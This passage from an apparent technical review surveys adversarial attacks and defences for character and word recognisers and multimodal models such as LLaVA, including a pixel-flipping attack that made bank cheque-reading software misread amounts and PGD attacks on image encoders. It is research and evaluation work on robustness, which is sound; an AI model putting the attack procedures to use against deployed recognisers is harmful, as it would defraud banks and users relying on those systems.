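Characters also differ from photographs in their pixel values. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a background pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, but if the recogniser first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, it undoes both changes. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and most of these lie along the edges of strokes. Rounding would destroy much of a photograph,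 because many of its pixels have intermediate values.

Adversarial training finds a similar trick by itself. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each had a single nonzero weight and computed

ReLU(αx − β)

for a pixel x and constants α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, a background pixel gives an output of zero even after an attacker has raised it by 0.3. The rest of the network therefore receives three copies of the digit, each with a different threshold. The group also tried to build these features in by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

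Rounding the input completely works better. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary network on rounded digits and compared it with Mądry's network. They ran many attacks on each network and counted an image as correct only if every attack failed. In the last column, the attacker may change up to 12 pixels by any amount.

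| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD training (Mądry) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded input | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding alone gives almost three-quarters of the ℓ∞ robustness of PGD training. The median smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation is 0.34 for both networks, so part of the difference at 0.3 comes from testing at the same budget that Mądry's group used in training.

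The PGD-trained network does much worse under the other two budgets. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Its good ℓ2 results in Mądry's tests came from attacks with PGD, which relies on gradients. An attack that uses only the network's decisions found errors at a median ℓ2 distance of 1.4. The thresholds probably mask the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found thresholding filters in a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks but not in networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. These filters often accompanied weakness to gradient-free attacks, though their number did not predict the amount of masking.

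ℓ∞ results on digits are therefore a poor guide to results on photographs, and vice versa. Under attack, Mądry's method was about twice as accurate on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST budget was almost ten times as large. If a scanner rounds its input, the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 affects only pixels within 0.031 of the threshold, so the scanner may need no other defence against perturbations of that size. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), an MNIST network with a rounding step also needed much less adversarial training to reach comparable robustness.

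However, rounding makes a gradient penalty on the original pixels useless, because the derivative of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, which makes the input gradient g zero. The penalty would have to be applied to the rounded image, treating its pixels as continuous.

ABS, in the last two rows of the table, is Schott's own classifier. It trains a generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. Without rounding, it is the most robust of the five under the ℓ2 budget, and with rounding it is the most robust to changes in a few pixels. But it evaluates 8,000 random starting points per class for every image before refining the best one. That means 80,000 evaluations for ten digits, and it would mean about 30 million for 3,755 Chinese characters. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not scale efficiently to more classes.

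### Attacks that flip pixels

Many text-recognition systems convert their input to pure black and white, so an attacker has to flip pixels from one to the other. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* why standard attacks do badly on these systems. PGD's small steps disappear when the system rounds the image. Steps large enough to survive rounding flip many pixels, because a gradient attack changes every pixel at once.

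Their attack, SCAR, uses only the classifier's output probabilities:

1. Test the pixels next to the last one flipped, and those that had a large effect in the previous round. The effect of a pixel is the fall in the correct label's probability when it flips.
2. If the largest effect is at least 0.1, flip that pixel.
3. Otherwise, test every pixel on a border between black and white, and flip the one with the largest effect.
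4. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Step 1 reduces the number of queries because pixels with large effects tend to be close together and to keep their effect from one round to the next. Restricting step 3 to borders makes the changes look like slightly ragged edges instead of isolated specks.

A simpler version of SCAR, which tests every pixel in every round, had to flip at most 7 of the 784 pixels to fool a 99.0% accurate network on 80% of the MNIST digits. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries, and both versions succeeded on nearly all the digits and lowercase letters. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, ECoBA, that flips pixels in pairs, one in the background and one in the character, so that the total amount of ink stays the same.

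Commercial systems were vulnerable too. Balkanski and colleagues licensed cheque-reading software used by major US banks. It reads the amount in figures and the amount in words separately, and flags any disagreement. Their attack made the software misread both as the same wrong amount on 19 of 111 cheques. When the software was confident of the wrong amount, the attack had flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words.

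When pixels are flipped, the appropriate gradient penalty changes to the ℓ∞ norm of g, because to first order flipping k pixels raises the loss by at most k times the largest absolute entry of g. This is the p = 1 case in Lyu's family. But a flip is the largest change a pixel can undergo, so the linear approximation may be far off. SCAR avoids this problem by measuring the effect of each flip directly.

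### When one stroke changes the character

Black-and-white images do not have to be easy to attack. Balkanski and colleagues prove that for images of d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that withstands

d/4 − √(2d · ln m)/2

flips. For 64 × 64 images and 3,755 classes, this comes to 894 of the 4,096 pixels. The proof chooses the classifier's weights at random, which makes the classes differ in nearly half the pixels. Real characters are much closer together. A single dot turns 大 ("big") into 太 ("too"), and one horizontal stroke turns 日 ("sun") into 目 ("eye").

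Suppose an image of 太 differs from an image of 大 only in the dot, which covers 20 pixels. An attacker who can change each image by half the distance between them can turn both into the same intermediate image, and no classifier can give that image both labels.

| Measure | Distance from 大 to 太 | Budget at which the two can meet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| Flipped pixels | 20 | 10 |

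The pair stays separable under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, but not under a budget of 12 pixel flips. Balkanski's group allowed flips equal to a fifth of each character's ink pixels. If 大 has 400 ink pixels, that is 80 flips, four times as many as it takes to draw the dot. A flip budget for Chinese would therefore have to depend on how close the most similar character is.

Even when the pair remains separable, the budget may allow a change that a person would read as another character. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can add the dot in light grey, which some readers would take for part of the character and others for a smudge. With 8/255, the dot would be practically invisible. A classifier that rounds its input erases the grey dot and outputs 大, and a standard robustness test counts that as correct.

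Making a digit classifier more stable can make it miss a real change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives pairs of MNIST images that people label differently but that become identical after rounding. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) produced changes that alter a digit's label, and tested them on adversarially trained networks and on networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. The changes stayed within the budget, sometimes within the guaranteed one, and the networks' labels differed from those a group of people gave. Bartoldson's group found a related problem on CIFAR-10, where some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. For Chinese, where a dot can decide the label, readers should check the attacked images before anyone treats the original labels as correct.

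### Cleaning the image with TopoReformer

Another kind of defence leaves the recogniser unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation first. Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025), in *TopoReformer*, do this with a series of networks trained only on clean images, without adversarial examples or a gradient penalty:

1. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it.
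2. A second autoencoder, the "reformer", adjusts the reconstruction to resemble what the classifier expects.
3. An auxiliary module feeds the code from the first autoencoder into the middle of the second.
4. The original classifier labels the result.

The reformer is trained with a loss that favors outputs that stay close to the first reconstruction and that the frozen classifier labels correctly. The reformer at first tended to make little use of the auxiliary module, so Kumar and colleagues froze its encoder for a warm-up period, which forced the module to learn.

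The first autoencoder's training loss adds a topological term to the usual reconstruction error. The term comes from persistent homology, which joins points into clusters as the permitted distance between them grows and records the distances at which clusters merge. Take three images A, B and C at distances AB = 3, BC = 4 and AC = 5. A and B join at distance 3, and C joins them at 4. The distance AC changes nothing, since all three are already connected. If the distances between their codes are AB = 3, BC = 6 and AC = 5, the loss compares the two relevant image distances with the corresponding code distances:

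½[(3 − 3)² + (4 − 6)²] = 2

It then does the same in the other direction. Among the codes, the merging distances are AB and AC. These match the AB and AC distances among the images, so the second term is zero and the total is 2.

Kumar and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that small perturbations seldom break the continuity of strokes and loops within a character. But each point in this calculation is a whole image from a training batch, so the loss preserves the distances between characters and does not directly measure whether a 6 still has its loop.

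### What the TopoReformer tests measured

These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's images that the classifier identifies with how often it is right when it predicts that class. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that causes an error, and a larger constant c puts more weight on causing the error.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, TopoReformer | EMNIST, no defence | EMNIST, TopoReformer |
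|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 96.74% | 97.70% | 84.87% | 84.53% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 96.62% | 97.62% | 72.66% | 83.79% |
| Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.01 | 30.41% | 65.86% | 36.54% | 69.66% |
| Carlini–Wagner, c = 10 | 4.30% | 75.15% | 33.85% | 68.82% |

The PGD results on MNIST provide almost no evidence about the defence, because the attack barely lowers the undefended classifier's score. Its budget of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels, a thirtieth of the usual 0.3. In tests by Schott and colleagues, the median perturbation needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network was 0.08. TopoReformer improves the F1 score by one point, but there was little more to gain.

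The results on letters are more informative. At 0.01, the full defence raised the F1 score by 11 points. But the two autoencoders alone reached 89.51%, so adding the auxiliary module and its warm-up training lowered the score by almost six points. At 0.005, the full defence did slightly worse than no defence.

With TopoReformer, the MNIST classifier also did better under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack than under the weaker one, although a stronger attack should not help the defender. This is probably because the attack targeted the classifier without the autoencoders, so its perturbations were not designed to survive cleaning.

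Kumar and colleagues did run adaptive tests, using two techniques from Athalye's group. BPDA computes gradients using a smooth approximation, and EOT averages gradients over random draws. The table shows each attack's success rate, so lower figures are better for the defence.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, TopoReformer | EMNIST, no defence | EMNIST, TopoReformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.05% | 9.19% | 97.73% | 28.32% |
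| EOT and BPDA | 99.70% | 36.59% | 98.69% | 44.26% |
| BPDA | 99.60% | 81.14% | 95.30% | 84.46% |

BPDA alone largely defeats TopoReformer, cutting its F1 score to 15.65% on MNIST and 12.77% on EMNIST. Adding EOT should not weaken the attack, because an attacker who gains nothing from EOT's averaging can leave it out. The combined attack succeeds much less often, which suggests that it was poorly tuned or run at a different strength. The BPDA scores are therefore the best available estimate of TopoReformer's robustness, and a better attack could lower that estimate further.

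Kumar and colleagues instead take the low success of EOT as evidence that the defence does more than obscure gradients. They suggest that the topological loss limits how abruptly the code can change but leaves fine local curvature that BPDA can exploit. But BPDA is designed to get past a step whose gradients are unusable, so if the defence masks gradients, we would expect BPDA to succeed where EOT fails.

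A simpler and more informative test would be to run PGD on the whole pipeline at 0.3, which would allow a direct comparison with the 89.3% of Mądry's MNIST network. Persistent homology is needed only in training, so at test time the pipeline consists of ordinary networks and an attacker can compute gradients through all of them. The adaptive tests don't allow this comparison because Kumar and colleagues increased the attack strength until the undefended classifier failed, instead of fixing a standard budget.

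They also tried the first autoencoder on words, by cutting each word into characters, cleaning these one at a time and putting the word back together. An attack that hides its perturbation in a watermark succeeded at least 98.9% of the time against five word recognisers without the autoencoder, and between 44% and 88% with it.

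## Words in photographs: attacking and training sequence recognisers

Scene text recognition means reading words in photographs, such as shop signs and street names. Typically one program finds each word and crops it out of the picture, and a second, the recogniser, turns the crop into a string of letters. A recogniser can make more kinds of error than a classifier of single characters. It can add or drop letters as well as confuse them, so it might misread "horse" as "hoarse", "hose" or "house". PGD and adversarial training still apply, since they need only a loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels. But a recogniser's loss can be less closely tied to its output than a classifier's, which limits what a defence based on the loss can guarantee.

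### From image columns to letters

A recogniser usually has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder's convolutional layers turn the image into a row of feature vectors, one for each narrow vertical strip. Recurrent layers often carry information along the row, so each vector also reflects neighbouring letters. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes the network in Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR). The network shrinks the image threefold in each direction, summarises each remaining column in 64 numbers, and outputs probabilities for 111 characters in every column. A line of text 300 pixels wide therefore gives 100 sets of probabilities.

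The columns far outnumber the letters, and the training labels do not mark where each letter begins. CTC handles this by adding an extra symbol, the blank. The decoder takes one symbol per column, merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so that c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Any sequence that reduces to a word is a valid alignment of that word, and "cat" has 84 alignments in six columns. A double letter needs a blank between the two copies. If only one column separates the two o's of "book", an attacker can change the output to "bok" by turning that blank into another o.

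CTC treats the columns as independent once the image is given, so the probability of an alignment is the product of its column probabilities. The probability of a word is the sum over all its valid alignments, and the loss is

L_CTC = −log Σ_a Π_t p_t(a_t)

where a runs over the valid alignments and p_t(a_t) is the probability of the symbol that a has in column t. Speech recognition uses the same loss, with moments of sound in place of image columns.

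An attention decoder predicts one letter at a time. At each step it assigns a weight to each column, then predicts the next letter from the weighted columns and the previous letters. Its loss is the sum of −log p over the letters, where p is the probability of the correct letter given the correct earlier letters, with no sum over alignments. In use, the decoder continues from its own output, so one wrong letter can lead to errors in those that follow.

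### A low loss with the wrong output

Suppose an image has two columns, the only symbols are "a" and the blank, and the correct word is "a". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first column and 0.7 in the second. An attack lowers these to 0.3 and 0.4.

| Alignment | Text | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | a | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| a, blank | a | 0.18 | 0.18 |
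| blank, a | a | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| blank, blank | nothing | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The attack lowers the probability of the word "a" from 0.88 to 0.58, which is still higher than that of the empty string. The loss rises only from 0.13 to 0.54. But many systems decode greedily, taking the likeliest symbol in each column. After the attack, that symbol is the blank in both columns, so these systems output nothing.

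Beam search reduces this problem. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable alignments as it moves across the columns and adds together the probabilities of those that give the same text. Here it would output "a" if it kept all four. Tesseract uses beam search, whereas the speech recogniser in *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition* (2021) uses greedy decoding because it is faster.

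A bound on the CTC loss therefore does not by itself guarantee the right transcript. In the two-column case, greedy decoding is certain to output "a" only if the word's probability is above 0.75, since "a" must then be the likeliest symbol in at least one column. An attention decoder multiplies the letter probabilities, so if the whole word has a probability above 0.5, every letter does too, and choosing the likeliest letter at each step gives the right word. A worst-case loss below 0.69, which corresponds to a word probability above 0.5, would thus guarantee the output of an attention model, however long the word.

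A high loss does not mean the output is wrong, either. If a CTC network gives the right symbol a probability of 0.6 in each of ten columns, greedy decoding returns the correct word. But that alignment has a probability of only 0.006, so the loss is about 5 if other alignments for the same word add little.

An attack that only raises the loss may therefore miss errors it could have caused, and a fair test has to run the decoder that the system uses. Some attacks target the transcript directly. Guo and colleagues describe one on ASTER, an attention recogniser. Its objective sums the margins by which the correct letters outscore their rivals. A further factor brings the objective close to zero as soon as any letter is wrong, because the attacker needs only one wrong letter. The attack succeeded on every image tried from four standard datasets.

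### From letters to words

Word accuracy falls as words get longer. If letter errors are independent, 95% accuracy per letter gives 74% accuracy on six-letter words and about 66% (0.95⁸) on eight-letter words. A recogniser would need 98.7% accuracy per letter to read 90% of eight-letter words correctly.

Real errors are not independent. Word accuracy could be as high as 95% if they all fall in the same few badly blurred words, or as low as 60% if no word contains more than one. An attacker who wants any mistake pushes results towards the lower figure, because spoiling a second letter in the same word gains nothing. The norm also matters, because an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every letter by the full ε, while an ℓ2 budget applies to the whole image and the attacker can use all of it on the weakest letter.

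Character accuracy alone would make the autoencoder defence from Kumar and colleagues look much better than it was. On CRNN, a standard CTC recogniser, the defence raised the share of characters read correctly under the watermark attack from 48.13% to 71%, but the attack still succeeded 78.83% of the time.

### Attacks on printed and photographed words

Researchers showed between 2018 and 2020 that undefended recognisers are about as easy to fool as undefended classifiers. Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract with full knowledge of its network. They looked for an image x′ that minimises

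c · L_CTC(x′, target word) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where c sets how much the attacker cares about the target compared with the size of the change. The targets were antonyms that look alike, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend". They rendered 120 pairs in 16 fonts, and in 13 of the fonts Tesseract read more than 90% of the words as their opposites. Plain Courier was the most resistant, at 79%.

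Song and Shmatikov also found that they could not build an attack from letters perturbed in advance. A perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", because the recurrent layers make the output for each letter depend on its neighbours. Physical attacks were even harder, because the changes needed to survive printing and scanning were generally so large that Tesseract rejected the image as too noisy, although one word did survive.

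*Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2018) altered photographs of words so that CRNN read them as other common words of the same length. The method adjusts the balance between the two terms during the search, which avoids trying many values by hand. In an experiment on rows of MNIST digits, the alignments changed only in the columns near the targeted digit, usually within the first hundred steps, and the rest of the search reduced the perturbation. So within a whole word the attack is largely local, much like an attack on a single character.

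*What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest of these studies. It tests attacks on three CTC recognisers (CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net) and two attention recognisers (RARE and TRBA), using seven datasets of real photographs. Before the attacks, the five models read between 64% and 94% of the words correctly, depending on the dataset. The targeted attack was meant to make the model output a chosen string that differed from the correct one by two letters. In the untargeted attack, any mistake counted as a success.

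All three groups measured perturbations with pixel values from −1 to 1. The lengths in this table are half the published ones, to match the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Success | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | Opposite word | 79% to 97% | 1.37 to 1.68 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Another word of equal length | 99.96% to 100% | 0.63 to 1.34 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two chosen letters | 99.2% to 100% | 0.48 to 0.72 |
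| Xu and colleagues | Any mistake | 94.9% to 100% | 0.13 to 0.63 |

A grey 32 × 100-pixel word image, the size Yuan and colleagues used for their rows of digits, has 3,200 values, close to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. On images of about this size, most of the untargeted attacks by Xu and colleagues would fit within that budget on average.

The figures for two chosen letters may be somewhat too low. Xu and colleagues also compared one-letter and two-letter changes on one dataset, ICDAR 2015. The lengths in their main results for that dataset nearly match the one-letter lengths in the comparison, and the two-letter lengths are about a quarter larger.

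The success rates also do not convert directly into robust accuracy at a standard budget. Each attack ran until it succeeded or reached its limit. Xu and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at 0.2 on their scale, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels and three times the usual 8/255. Their results show that ordinary recognisers have almost no robustness at that cap, but do not include accuracy at smaller caps.

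Transferred attacks were much weaker. Examples made for one recogniser fooled another between 6% and 33% of the time. Those made for CRNN transferred best, although CRNN has a much simpler architecture than the other models. Xu and colleagues also submitted 800 altered words to Baidu's commercial OCR service and counted between 21% and 27% as successes, depending on the model and the type of attack. They point out that Baidu's list of characters may differ from that of their own models, so the perturbation may not have caused all of these successes.

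Attackers can also change a few pixels by a large amount. Guo and colleagues compare the gradient attacks by Xu's group, which altered between 1,131 and 2,346 pixels per image, with a later black-box attack, AD2E. AD2E starts from many random sets of pixel changes, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that bring the recogniser closest to a mistake. It fooled four of the five recognisers on at least 97% of the words by changing about seven pixels or fewer. A recogniser trained only against small ℓ∞ perturbations might well remain vulnerable to such an attack, as Mądry's MNIST network was.

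### Does adversarial training carry over?

Untargeted attacks on recognisers are fast enough to use in training. Xu's group needed an average of 1.6 to 10.2 steps, depending on the model and dataset, comparable to the seven PGD steps in Mądry's CIFAR-10 training. Yet few researchers have trained recognisers this way. Guo and colleagues call adversarial training the most effective known defence against white-box attacks, but the training experiments they cite for this are on general image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (August 2026) still listed adversarial training as something to evaluate for OCR services that return only a string of text.

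The most direct test is *Accurate and Robust Scene Text Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published this manuscript at ICASSP, a conference on speech and signal processing. They generated adversarial examples during training, as Mądry's group did, and added their own regularisation method. They tested the recogniser on seven public datasets of real images.

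According to the abstract, adversarial training made the recogniser more robust and more accurate on clean images, especially low-resolution ones. The gain in accuracy is surprising because adversarial training usually makes natural-image classifiers less accurate. Yang and colleagues suggest viewing it as data augmentation in which the alterations depend on the model, and say that it works alongside ordinary augmentation. They also say that a robust recogniser needs a large training set.

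The abstract does not report accuracies or specify the loss, recognisers, budgets or attacks. "Regularization" could mean a stability term as in TRADES, a gradient penalty or something else. The result is therefore encouraging evidence that adversarial training helps on words, but it does not show how much robustness would remain under a strong attack adapted to the decoder. The gain in clean accuracy depends less on the choice of attack and has several possible explanations.

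### Why clean accuracy might rise

*Small budgets* would help explain why accuracy did not drop in Yang's experiments, if Yang used them, but something else probably made it rise. Weak one-step perturbations improved clean accuracy in the 2015 experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, while PGD training at 8/255 lowered it. But even at 2/255, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 classifier by almost two points.

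Synthetic training data is a more promising explanation. Labelled photographs of words are expensive, so most recognisers learn from words that a program has drawn in various fonts and pasted onto backgrounds. The five models that Xu's group attacked had learned from 14.4 million such images and no photographs. A CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on the same kind of pictures it was trained on, but these recognisers are used on photographs with blur, glare and odd angles that the program may never have drawn.

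*Revisiting Scene Text Recognition* (2023) tested 13 recognisers trained on synthetic images. They averaged 87.03% accuracy on the usual benchmarks but only 66.53% on a broader collection of real images. *Data Augmentation for Scene Text Recognition* addresses the mismatch between synthetic and real images with 36 ways of distorting training images to imitate real conditions, such as the effects of camera sensors. These distortions improved the accuracy of six recognisers by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Adversarial distortions could plausibly help too, by discouraging the network from relying on details found only in synthetic images.

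One could check this by training a recogniser on real labelled photographs, with and without adversarial examples, and repeating the comparison with synthetic images. If the synthetic data is responsible for the gain, the gain should shrink or disappear with real photographs. The size of the synthetic sets may also matter, since 14.4 million images is 288 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set, and extra data raised both accuracies on CIFAR-10. But robust classifiers in those experiments still did not overtake ordinary ones on clean images, so the amount of data could explain a smaller loss of clean accuracy more easily than a gain.

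The improvement on low-resolution images may have a separate cause. In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) find that adversarially trained models rely on low-frequency features, meaning broad shapes, and neglect fine detail. They treat this as a weakness, but a network that doesn't depend on fine detail should lose less accuracy on tiny or blurred photographs, where that detail is already missing. Blurring sharp test words step by step would test this explanation. If it is right, the adversarially trained recogniser should gain an advantage as the blur increases, and might do worse on sharp words that differ only in a small mark, such as an accent.

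Other work on text has used adversarial training to improve accuracy rather than security. *BusiNet* (2022) trains a network to find text in business documents and adds ℓ2 PGD examples to help it cope with unknown kinds of noise. The reasoning is that an adversarial example is the hardest nearby image for the current weights, so the network learns more from it than from a random distortion. *Adversarial Training with OCR Modality Perturbation for Scene-Text Visual Question Answering* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the OCR input of a system that answers questions about text in pictures, to stop the system from overfitting to text the OCR program misread.

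A fair comparison would also include a recogniser trained for the same number of updates with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations. Without this control, readers cannot tell how much of a gain comes from the adversarial direction of the perturbations and how much from training on altered images at all.

Augmentation mainly defends against alterations that resemble those in training. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) illustrates this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The defender makes the adversarial images, and the attacker trains a network to read them. Five networks had adversarial training with randomly chosen budgets of up to 16 brightness levels. One of them, a ResNet-50, reached 96.18% accuracy in training but read only 3.96% of the protected CAPTCHAs. Those CAPTCHAs also contained fake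 foreground patterns and shifted colour channels, which were not part of the networks' training.

### A gradient penalty for the CTC loss

In principle, a gradient penalty needs only a new loss. With CTC in place of the cross-entropy, the squared ℓ2 penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested gives the training loss

L_CTC(x) + λ‖g‖², where g = ∂L_CTC/∂x

For an ℓ∞ budget, the matching penalty from Lyu's derivation is ε‖g‖₁.

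The input gradient has a fairly simple form. Let z_t(k) be the network's score for symbol k in column t, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let G_t(k) be the share of the word's total probability that comes from alignments with symbol k in column t. *Peak-First CTC* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability p_t(k) as −G_t(k)/p_t(k). Carrying this back through the scores to the pixels gives

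g = Σ_t Σ_k (p_t(k) − G_t(k)) · ∂z_t(k)/∂x

In an ordinary classifier, the bracket would be the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct label and minus 0 for the others. Here G replaces that 1 or 0, and it is often a fraction because the word does not determine which column a letter belongs to.

In the two-column example, the first column has p = 0.6 and G = 0.6/0.88 = 0.68 for "a", so its bracket is −0.08. The second column's bracket is −0.10. The attack lowers the score of "a" by 1.25 in each column. To first order this should raise the loss by 0.22, but the actual rise is 0.42. Greedy decoding already fails when the scores have fallen by 0.85, although the word still has a probability of 0.70 and the loss has risen by only 0.24.

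The penalty thus has two weaknesses. One, shared by all gradient penalties, is that the loss can rise faster away from the training image. The other comes from the decoder. A recogniser with greedy decoding might do better with a penalty on the margin in each column, the amount by which the best symbol leads the next. This would resemble applying Finlay and Oberman's bound, which uses the gap between the correct label and its closest rival, to each column. But it would need a target symbol for every column, which CTC was designed to avoid. The symbols could come from the network's own output on the clean image whenever that output is correct.

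Computing either penalty exactly requires double backpropagation through the recurrent layers and the sum over alignments. The finite-difference estimate that Finlay and Oberman used for ImageNet would avoid this. Tesseract's network might suit a penalty better than many image classifiers do, because its convolutional layer uses tanh, a smooth activation, and its recurrent layers are of a type that normally uses smooth activations too. In the ImageNet experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz's group, smooth activations made a very large difference to how well the penalty worked.

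One arXiv search for "input gradient regularization for CTC loss sequence recognition robustness" found no experiment with an input-gradient penalty on a recogniser, which is weak evidence that none exists. The search did find speech papers that regularise the outputs of CTC models. One method in *CR-CTC* (2024) discourages outputs that put a letter's whole probability into a single moment. It averages the probabilities at each moment with those just before and after, using weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and penalises the difference between the original and the average.

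Smoothing of this kind is not obviously good for robustness. Suppose three columns give "a" probabilities of 0, 1 and 0. Complete smoothing would change these to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The word "a" would still have a probability of 0.69, but the slightest attack on the middle column would make a greedy decoder output nothing. The actual penalty has a small weight and would not smooth the outputs this much.

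A loss term like the one in TRADES may be a better fit. It would sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs on the clean and attacked images over all columns. Because CTC treats the columns as independent, this sum equals the divergence between the two distributions over alignments, which is always at least as large as the divergence between the resulting distributions over texts. In the two-column example, the sum is 0.38 and the divergence between the distributions over texts is 0.22. Training on the column sum would therefore also limit changes that are partly hidden when the alignment probabilities are added up for each text.

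The arXiv search did not cover Riemannian methods, and the ones described earlier concern classifiers with one label per image. The Fisher metric extends easily to CTC, as a sum over the columns:

F = Σ_t J_tᵀ(diag(p_t) − p_t p_tᵀ)J_t

where p_t is the vector of probabilities in column t and J_t is the Jacobian of that column's scores. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, F has rank at most 9. For Tesseract and a line of text 300 pixels wide, the limit is 6,400, because everything the network outputs passes through 64 numbers in each of 100 columns. If the line is 32 pixels high, it has 9,600 pixels, so a perturbation still has zero length under F in at least 3,200 independent directions. F therefore has no inverse here either, and could not serve as a perturbation budget without a correction.

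## Multimodal models that read text

Many systems now read text with a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images. An image encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer. Attackers can still use PGD, and since the output can be any sentence, they can also try to choose what the model writes.

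Most robustness research on multimodal models that read text uses LLaVA, an open model, with the image encoder from CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar feature vectors. Many multimodal models reuse this encoder, so a robust replacement could protect all of them. Researchers have mostly built such replacements by adversarial training on photographs of objects. TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, tests how far the protection extends to reading.

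### Keeping the features in place

An early method, TeCoA, trains CLIP's encoder adversarially as an ImageNet classifier. It compares the features of the attacked image with CLIP's features for the thousand class names. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that training on those names can distort the features of everything else. They also note that the comparison uses only the direction of the feature vector, so its length, which models such as LLaVA depend on, can drift.

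Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. Let φ be the encoder in training and φ₀ a frozen copy of the original. For each image x, FARE minimises

max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where the outer norm is ℓ2. PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image, and training pulls them back. The loss resembles the stability term in TRADES, but its target is fixed, so an encoder cannot lower it by giving every image the same features.

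The loss also covers clean images, because δ = 0 is within the budget. If the loss's true value for an image is r², the new encoder's clean features lie within r of the original ones, and an attack within the budget can move them by at most 2r. When r is small, the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the image's similarity to any caption hardly changes. For a feature vector of length 10 and r = 0.5, the cosine similarity changes by at most 0.1.

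FARE makes two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. Later methods change this procedure. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), for example, reintroduces language to guide the fine-tuning.

### Reading loses more than captioning

These are Schlarmann and colleagues' results for LLaVA, with FARE trained at 4/255. The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. The question scores are accuracies.

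| Test | Original, clean | FARE, clean | Clean score lost | FARE at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 102.4 | 11% | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 61.6 | 21% | 22.8 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5 | 68.3 | 8% | 30.5 |
| Questions about text (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 27.6 | 26% | 10.9 |

The same attack reduced both question scores to zero with the original encoder, so FARE's training on photographs does give reading some protection. But even without an attack, replacing the original encoder with FARE lowers the reading score by a larger share than the other scores. The attack then removes a similar share of FARE's clean score on every task, between 55% and 63%. Most of the extra damage to reading in LLaVA is therefore present before the attack.

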